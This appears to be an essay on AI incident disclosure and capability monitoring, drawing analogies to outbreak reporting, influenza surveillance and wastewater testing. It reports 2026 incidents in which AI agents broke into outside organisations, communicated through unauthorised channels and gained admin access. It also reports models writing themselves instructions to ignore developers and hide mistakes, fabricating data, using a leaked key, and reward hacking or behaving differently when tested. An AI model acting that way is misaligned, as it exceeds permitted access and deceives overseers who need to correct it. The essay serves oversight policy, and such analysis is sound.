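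In the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions because they would not stop the virus from spreading, but 47 states imposed them. Political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016) that governments used the restrictions as political cover, to avoid losing support at home. Her *Provoking Barriers* (2017) explains that a government that discovers an outbreak has a reason to hide it, because other states cannot credibly promise to refrain from restrictions once the outbreak becomes public.

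*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, delayed reports. Funding laboratories may therefore not be enough to speed up reporting. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that the delay was associated with a country's civil liberties and level of human development, which is consistent with both unwillingness and inability.

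Reports can also stall before a national government has to decide anything. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), field epidemiologists said that politics and bureaucracy hindered reports from local areas, as did shortages of staff, diagnostic tests and money. They thought a culture of reporting helped. Reports can stall in the same way at a large AI company when an engineer notices something odd and a manager has to decide whether it matters.

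### SARS, plague and Omicron

China took 87 days to tell WHO about SARS, but no treaty required it to report sooner, because the regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In late February 2003, a doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus to other countries. SARS infected more than 8,000 people, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* cites estimates that it cost the world economy $30 billion to $100 billion.

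China continued to conceal SARS cases after it had notified WHO. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. Within two weeks the official count for the city rose from 37 to 339, and the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts. This showed officials elsewhere in China that an insider might expose them and that they could lose their posts as a result.

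India suffered heavy economic losses from an outbreak that its government did not hide. In September 1994, doctors in Surat reported suspected pneumonic plague, and hundreds of thousands of people fled. Several countries stopped flights from India or banned its goods, although WHO had not recommended these measures. Fewer than 60 people died, but common estimates put the economic loss at around $2 billion. India could not have concealed an event that had emptied much of a city, so the case is more useful as evidence about the cost of an outbreak becoming public than about the choice to report it.

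South Africa's report of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 is a clearer case, because scientists there looked for the variant, found it early and announced it on 25 November 2021. By the next day the United Kingdom had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and other countries soon followed. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Malani and Laxminarayan predicted this effect for better tests.

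South Africa reported the variant anyway. Laboratories in other countries were also sequencing the virus, and one of them would probably have found the variant within days, so the government would have gained very little by concealing it.

The rules on outbreaks are supposed to protect countries in South Africa's position. States agree to notify each other early and, in return, to avoid health measures that harm trade unnecessarily. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) traces this bargain to an international conference on cholera in 1851. The current regulations require a state whose restrictions go beyond WHO's advice to explain its reasons, but WHO cannot make it lift them. An AI regulator could promise to treat companies leniently if they report incidents promptly, but it could not promise that their customers or investors would do the same.

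### Do AI developers have more to hide than states?

McGregor's argument about liability suggests that AI companies might have more reason to conceal incidents than governments have to conceal outbreaks. When a government reports an outbreak, exporters and hotels bear most of the cost, while an AI company pays its own damages. Its customers can also switch to a competitor much faster than a country can replace its imports. A company about to sell shares has a reason to postpone bad news until after the sale, although it may face penalties under securities law for doing so. An incident can also prompt new regulation of the whole industry, so rival companies share an interest in keeping incidents quiet.

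Developers also get less in return for reporting than countries do. A country with an outbreak can receive vaccines and a team of specialists, but no organisation offers an AI company anything comparable. The help in Malani and Laxminarayan's equation therefore has no equivalent for AI companies. Their draft lists companies with defective products as a similar problem, because the public authority can offer help or leniency while consumers can only refuse to buy.

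Companies, however, have less power than governments to prevent discovery. An authoritarian state can censor the press and detain doctors. OpenAI had no such power over Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in first. Staff at AI companies also move between employers and talk to journalists. A company that lied about an incident would have trouble hiring the researchers it needs.

Whether a developer has more reason than a state to conceal an incident depends largely on who holds the evidence. When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim has its own logs, so the incident is likely to be discovered. When a model misbehaves inside a training run, only the developer can see it. A chatbot conversation that harms a user falls between the two, because the user has a copy of only that conversation.

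### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The table gives the time from the first known event to the first public account. For the developers' internal incidents, it covers two of the six that OpenAI published in September.

| Incident | Event | First public account | Time between them | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 5 days from the start | Hugging Face |
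| Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | At least three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Posts on a German wiki by OpenAI's agents | Earlier in 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Several weeks at least | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| File uploaded to the internet so that an OpenAI model could cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months | OpenAI |
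| Workbook uploaded so that OpenAI's agents could share it | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months | OpenAI |

The incident that a victim disclosed became public far sooner than those that developers disclosed. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased because it excludes incidents that companies have concealed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026), Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

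A long gap between an incident and its report can mean that the company failed to notice the incident or that it noticed and said nothing. The first problem requires better monitoring, which would not make a company report what it already knows. Heavier penalties for silence could help only with the second.

OpenAI's delay over the Hugging Face attack was mainly due to a failure to detect that its own agents were responsible, which it realised only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had gone public. By 31 July it had also found that the agents had reached more outside organisations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

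The wiki posts show that an incident can go undisclosed after it is detected. Outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

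Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the matter hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) repeats that claim and includes a spokesperson's statement that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI's explanation was that the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for someone else, while the wiki posts looked like a research finding. That explanation may well have been sincere, but security teams work to deadlines and researchers publish when they think a paper is ready, so OpenAI's choice of category determined how long the public waited.

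OpenAI has admitted to a similar habit. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes its statement that earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited until it had several examples to report together, or included them in the documents that accompany a new model. A doctor who saved up cases of unusual infections for a journal article would delay the response to an outbreak without meaning to hide anything.

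Anthropic's case is harder to classify because it depends on when the company discovered the break-ins. Its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic discovered this only in July, it failed to detect the break-ins for about three months but disclosed them quickly. If it knew in May, it would also have to explain why it didn't disclose them sooner.

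OpenAI's disclosure may have influenced the timing of that disclosure. Once the Hugging Face break-in was public, developers searched their own records and found the similar incidents that Matias and Zhang describe. The Hugging Face disclosure probably exposed more incidents than any reporting law has so far. Health agencies rely on the same effect when they send an alert, since doctors who know what to look for find cases they would otherwise have missed.

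It also made disclosure less risky. In July, a developer that admitted to a break-in could expect to stand out, but by September customers had reason to suspect that every developer had similar incidents in its logs. Malani and Laxminarayan would expect such suspicion to encourage reporting, and OpenAI published its six internal incidents 11 days after confirming the wiki posts. However, public pressure and the company's wish to influence future standards could explain the timing equally well.

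### The 7-1-7 target

Public health has a standard for judging such delays. In 2021 the former CDC director Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed that countries detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete the first steps of the response within the next seven days. These steps include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients. Because each stage has its own limit, a country can see which one is slow.

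Countries often miss the target in real outbreaks. In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Aaron Bochner and colleagues examined 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 49% |
| All three | | 27% |

Notification was the most reliable stage, though nearly a third of events missed its target. Roughly half of these health threats took more than a week to detect, even in systems that exist to find them, so late detection of an AI incident is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

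Hugging Face met the detection target by learning of the break-in within five days of its start. OpenAI missed it by two days. OpenAI moved to contain the agents on the day it identified them, but it was still finding affected organisations in the second week, so it did not complete an adequate response within seven days. If Reuters is right, OpenAI missed the notification target for the wiki posts by weeks. Notification is the target that outbreaks most often meet, and it depends most on willingness and least on technical skill.

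A doctor notifies a health authority, which can keep the report private while it investigates. But no authority was clearly responsible for handling reports about the wiki posts, so OpenAI could only tell the public or tell nobody outside the company. A confidential channel to a regulator would make a one-day target much more reasonable. Among current legal deadlines, only California's rule for imminent danger is that short.

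### OpenAI's disclosure policy

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. Its definition of misalignment includes unauthorised actions, evasion of oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The framework therefore covers much more than California's or the EU's reporting laws, including near misses, which those laws mostly leave out.

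Any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assess it and assign it to one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- incidents that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- incidents that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- incidents that need a larger investigation, usually complex cases that involve other organisations.

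*OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News, 2026) points out that the last track has no fixed timetable. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it may also delay details for security or legal reasons.

The six reports cover some small incidents and some strange ones:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. It put them in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
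- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users and to invent missing historical data.
- A model answering a question about earnings in a California county used an access key that someone had accidentally left public. When this failed to produce the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites so that they could cite them or search for similar images.
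- Models in separate training exercises exchanged messages through an internal software repository.
- Agents that had instructions to use only local files uploaded a workbook to the internet to share it.

None of these incidents had serious consequences, and no outsider had reported them. A company that cared only about its immediate losses would have kept quiet, so the simple model does not fully explain the disclosure. The reports are useful to other developers, who can now check whether their own models alter their summaries. A developer that relied on those summaries to find incidents could miss this behaviour.

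OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, but the earliest incident took place in October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI may have discovered that incident only in the spring, which would suggest slow detection, or it may have used the phrase loosely, which would suggest slow disclosure.

The policy's main weakness is that its deadlines are strictest for the simplest cases. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen under the larger investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious incident in the company's history would therefore have had no deadline. The wiki posts also involved other organisations' websites, so they might have gone on the same track, and the policy might not have shortened the silence that prompted it. Public health agencies do the reverse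 by asking doctors to telephone about urgent cases before they have the details.

OpenAI could fix this by promising an initial notice within a fixed time for every case that affects someone outside the company. The notice would need only the date, the kind of system and what remained unknown. Victims could start checking their own records while the investigation continued.

OpenAI also decides what to publish. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This makes sense for research, but repeat cases of a familiar failure may never be published, even though they can matter most to anyone following a trend. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

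OpenAI employees who want an incident published but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, who are responsible for the company's finances and reputation and so have the most to lose from publication. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. If those reports include cases the company decides not to publish, they would limit its discretion more than the public reports do.

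### Protecting reports and the people who make them

Confidential reporting reduces the harm a developer risks by reporting an incident, even if the chance of discovery stays the same. A developer could tell a regulator about an incident within a day, and the regulator could warn others without naming the developer. Aviation's confidential system works roughly this way. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

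Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, because only a few companies train frontier models and a description of the behaviour might identify the developer. Incidents also cannot be kept confidential from their victims. If an agent copied a hospital's records, the hospital would need to know quickly, even if the developer objected. A confidential channel is best suited to near misses and internal incidents, where there is nobody outside to warn and little chance that anyone else will discover what happened.

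A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report will not count against the party that makes it. The US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure contains one. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's report to the government as evidence in court, although they can still sue over the attack and rely on other evidence. An AI law could include a similar provision, which would address much of McGregor's concern about liability without taking away victims' right to compensation.

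The safe harbour should not excuse the incident itself, because a developer that could escape all liability by reporting would have less reason to prevent incidents. The protection should also expire, for example 72 hours after discovery, so that a company that waits to see whether anyone notices loses it.

Neither remedy has much effect on a company determined to keep quiet, so in those cases the law has to rely on insiders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously. Such a policy helps when managers want to know about problems, but it is less reassuring when the concern is about the managers themselves, because the company would be enforcing the ban against itself.

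California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever uses it informed of progress. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who wanted to reveal the wiki posts would have had trouble meeting either condition.

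Lawmakers could protect any employee or contractor who tells a regulator, in good faith, about an incident that the company had a duty to report or had publicly promised to disclose. Including public promises matters because voluntary policies now cover far more than the law does. If OpenAI placed an incident on its slowest track and left it there, someone who worked on the incident could report the delay without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

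## Monitoring capabilities before harm occurs

Reporting laws and whistleblowers reveal events that have already happened. Public health agencies also look for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a bird virus with mutations that could help it spread between people. The AI equivalent is learning that a model could take over a company's network before anyone uses it to do so. Incident-reporting laws mostly don't cover such findings.

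A possible danger is harder to judge than an outbreak. In a salmonella outbreak, epidemiologists know that people are ill and look for the cause. A laboratory that finds a worrying virus in a duck has to judge the threat before anyone is ill, and most such viruses never start a pandemic. Barbara Han, an ecologist who predicts which bats carry Ebola viruses, told the National Academies workshop that most host animals are understudied and most pathogens undescribed.

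### How influenza laboratories look for the next pandemic

WHO has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952. Doctors in more than 120 countries swab patients with flu-like symptoms and send the swabs to a national influenza centre. The centre tries to identify the virus in each swab and forwards some of them, including any with a virus it cannot identify, to one of a few specialist laboratories.

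The specialists sequence each virus's genes, check whether antiviral drugs still work on it, and measure how far it has changed from earlier strains. To measure the change, they test the virus against blood serum from ferrets that have recovered from an older strain. If the ferrets' antibodies block the new virus only weakly, people with immunity to the older strain may be vulnerable to the new one. Twice a year, WHO's advisers use the results to choose strains for the next seasonal vaccine. They also prepare vaccine viruses against animal strains that have infected only a few people.

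The network finds more animal strains than anyone could prepare for, so the CDC ranks them with its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. Specialists score each strain from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including whether it spreads between laboratory animals, whether people have any immunity to it, and how many people it has infected. They then calculate two weighted averages, one for the chance that the virus will start to spread easily among people and one for the harm it would cause if it did. Human infections count most towards the first, and disease severity towards the second. The top criterion in each average carries about 29% of the weight and the bottom one 1%.

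An H7N9 bird flu strain from 2017 scored 6.5 for emergence and 7.5 for impact, among the tool's highest scores. The H5N1 strain that infected a Texas dairy worker in 2024 scored 5.79 and 6.12. Separate scores prevent a common confusion because, as Marc Lipsitch pointed out at the workshop, "low risk" can mean that an infection is unlikely, that it would do little harm, or both.

The CDC does not treat the scores as forecasts, and they are hard to check afterwards. China began vaccinating poultry against H7N9 in September 2017, and human cases, which had passed 700 the previous winter, almost stopped. No pandemic followed, but nobody can tell whether the high score was a false alarm or whether vaccination removed a real danger. The network also missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The virus came from pigs, which few laboratories were sampling, and it had already spread among people in Mexico by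 the time anyone identified it.

### What sewage can reveal

Influenza laboratories learn only about patients who see a doctor. Infected people shed some viruses into sewage whether or not they feel ill, and in September 2020 the CDC set up a national programme to monitor sewage for them. Treatment plant operators collect sewage, usually over 24 hours. A laboratory measures the amount of viral genetic material in it, and analysts adjust the result for water flow and the number of people served. Viral levels in sewage can rise several days before the case count. They do not show how many people are infected, because people shed different amounts, and the monitoring misses households with septic tanks, about one in five in the United States.

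The clearest success came in London, where British scientists repeatedly found related polioviruses between February and May 2022 in sewage from a plant that serves about four million people. No doctor had reported a case of paralysis. The health authorities offered an extra dose of vaccine to every child in London aged one to nine, and no paralysis followed. In New York State, laboratories tested stored sewage only after doctors diagnosed polio in a paralysed young man that July. The tests showed that the virus had been present since the spring.

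Nobody could tell from the London samples who was infected, but only because the samples covered so many people. The same method can help identify individuals in a small group. In August 2020, for example, the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of a single dormitory, tested all 311 residents and identified two infected students without symptoms.

### Capability tests and alarm levels

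A capability evaluation resembles the ferret test. Testers put a model in a controlled setting to estimate what it could do elsewhere.

Most frontier developers tie test results to thresholds. A developer describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that has it. The developer cannot safely test for the capability directly, so it uses proxy tasks and sets an alarm level somewhat below the point of danger. If a model reaches the alarm level, the developer must add the safeguards or show through closer study that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

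The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a series of results on hacking that can serve as an early warning. In one test, models try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly two working days. The table shows the average number of steps different models completed and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) AISI allowed them.

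| Model | Tokens allowed | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | About 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies best to poorly defended networks.

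In the two rows for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger budget alone raised the result by about 60%. In a guide to outside evaluations, OpenAI makes a similar point about the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work. A capability result therefore depends on the budget and harness as well as the model, and someone with a larger budget or a better harness could do more with the same model.

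AISI has also revised its estimate of the trend. In November 2025 it thought that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it found that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. The revision matters because the right alarm level depends on how fast models improve:

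alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks. Its developer tests it every three months and needs five months to build safeguards, so the developer needs eight months of lead time. If the length of tasks the model can complete doubles every eight months, the alarm level should be 20 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alarm level should be about 12 hours. If the developer kept the alarm level at 20 hours despite the faster growth, the model would become dangerous 4.7 months after passing it. A test three months after the model passed that level would leave the developer less than two months to build the safeguards.

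People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on whether its models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the second report, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

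Independent assessment matters more for AI models than for influenza viruses. A developer avoids the cost of new safeguards if it finds that its model is below a capability threshold, while an influenza laboratory gains nothing by giving a virus a low risk score.

### Who should hear about a dangerous capability?

A test gives useful warning only if the result reaches someone who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (Joe O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US system for reporting AI capabilities, such as finding software flaws, that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Developers, outside testers and others who discovered such a capability would report it to a government coordinator, and some would be legally required to do so. The coordinator would assess each report and pass serious ones to the agencies and companies best able to prepare a defence. The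 idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public.

No government has adopted the whole proposal. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report the results of some safety tests, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make such reports routine. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including test results, by the time they release the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. AISI and its American counterpart test some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

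These arrangements inform governments, but O'Brien and his colleagues also wanted to warn the people who would have to defend themselves. Anthropic did this on its own in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave early access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. However, Anthropic chose the recipients, and a hospital or a foreign power company had no office to apply to. A public coordinator could have chosen them with less regard to who was already a customer or partner.

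### Analysing use without reading conversations

Developers can monitor how people use a model much as health agencies monitor wastewater. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that looks for patterns in conversations with its Claude models without showing analysts the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then names each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, just as a sample from a large treatment plant does not single out any one household. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. It has also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

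If the share of conversations about altering viruses rose sharply, a health agency would want to know, even if nobody had done anything illegal. But Clio only reports groups of conversations above a minimum size, so it might miss rare and severe misuse, such as five people planning an attack. To find such cases, developers use automated filters that flag individual conversations. This is closer to testing every student in a dormitory, and it needs stronger privacy safeguards.

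Sewage testers did not produce the virus and usually cannot trace a sample to a person, whereas Anthropic runs Clio on its own product and can, for safety investigations, trace a group of conversations to the accounts involved. The results would be more credible if a regulator chose some of the categories and, as with the grading of harmful replies, an independent team checked a sample. The same system could also supply the usage figures analysts need to calculate rates.

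### Models that recognise a test

Laboratories sometimes get misleading results from a virus. For example, influenza viruses acquire mutations when technicians grow them in hens' eggs, but scientists can detect this error by growing the same virus in other cells.

Unlike viruses, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned about being in a test, and the researchers showed that this reasoning made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

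Evaluation awareness is less of a problem in tests of what a model can do than in tests of what it tends to do. In a capability test, the concern is that a model will perform below its ability. Testers can check for this by training a copy on similar tasks, rewarding success, and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps. They have no such check for a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. The best evidence about a model's tendencies comes from records of its real work, which outsiders seldom see.

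### When the tasks become too easy

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. To find that point, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level. The measurements had become less precise just as the models became more dangerous.

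A laboratory can easily dilute a sample that is too concentrated for its instrument and measure it again. AI testers whose tasks are too easy for a model have to write harder ones and pay experts to work through them, and timing even one expert on a month-long task is expensive.

*AI #197*, a December 2026 blog post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI proposed following progress through the perplexity of its base models, and published those values over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The measure has no maximum score, so OpenAI can keep calculating it as models improve, but a fall in perplexity does not reveal whether a model has become better at writing poems or malware. A regulator could still use it to see that progress had sped up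 and that new tests of dangerous capabilities were due.

### Open and closed models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, test it and remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them. Testers do not need permission, and others can repeat their work years later. Outsiders can usually test only the version of a closed model that the company sells.

Even that limited access can be informative. Gray Swan, a security company, tests open and closed models for "reward hacking", or exploiting a gap in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, from SpaceXAI and Google, also did badly, at 50.9% and 62.8%.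 Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the conclusions, but it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, so it is not fully independent. Models that recognised the scenarios as tests may have hacked less often than they would in normal work.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test it in full | The developer and those it invites | Anyone with enough computing power |
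| Who can observe its use | The developer | Nobody centrally; hosting companies see part of it |
| What can follow a bad result | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Defenders can prepare, but existing copies remain |

No equivalent of Clio could cover open models, and a warning has less effect once the weights are public. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, although outsiders can test them more easily after release.

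### Exact copies and complete logs

AI testers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can copy a model exactly and developers can record everything it does.

Testers who have copies of a model can repeat an experiment, changing one detail at a time, and look for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is feasible with software but impossible with laboratory animals such as ferrets. This testing works only if they can also recreate the tools, files and other agents the model had around it, because a small difference may make the behaviour disappear.

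Logs made it possible to reconstruct much of the Hugging Face break-in. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Epidemiologists have no comparable record of how a disease spreads. But the agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, and an agent with that access might be able to alter the evidence. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Its staff had already spent about three weeks at each of Anthropic and OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the systems the companies use to monitor their own agents, and had found new ones at both.

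### Indonesia's influenza samples

The company that made a closed model owns its copies and logs. Governments have also treated viruses as property, even though nobody owns a virus in a wild duck.

At the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's network after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia might have been unable to buy that vaccine in a pandemic, and its government claimed sovereignty over viruses from its territory. For a time, the laboratories best equipped to notice a dangerous change in the virus had little material from Indonesia, where H5N1 had killed more people than in any other country.

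WHO's member states settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Vaccine manufacturers that use the network pay contributions totaling half the network's running costs, and those that receive samples make commitments in return, such as reserving at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine for WHO. The framework doesn't cover seasonal influenza or other diseases.

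The dispute suggests that owners may cooperate with monitoring if they get something in return. AI developers already have money and computing power, so they are more likely to want secrecy, early warning of threats found elsewhere, and some protection from liability. Technology can help with secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. Google DeepMind researchers explained that the method hides the tester's questions from Google. A developer therefore could not train its model to pass them. The method is less helpful when evaluators need to read logs or interview staff.

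### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's own monitoring. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

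On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to do the same. Since then, the main argument has been over what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had promised them freedom from "editorial control", but Reuters' sources, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic said that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

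Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing the withheld text. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

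METR had already begun a separate study inside Anthropic, and its results show what outsiders can learn from deeper access. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Capabilities on Anthropic's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed. METR also found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

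METR's report also cites informal polls in which staff thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure deserves the same caution as the survey METR criticised in May.

Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious because the report is about the danger of going faster. The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

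OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
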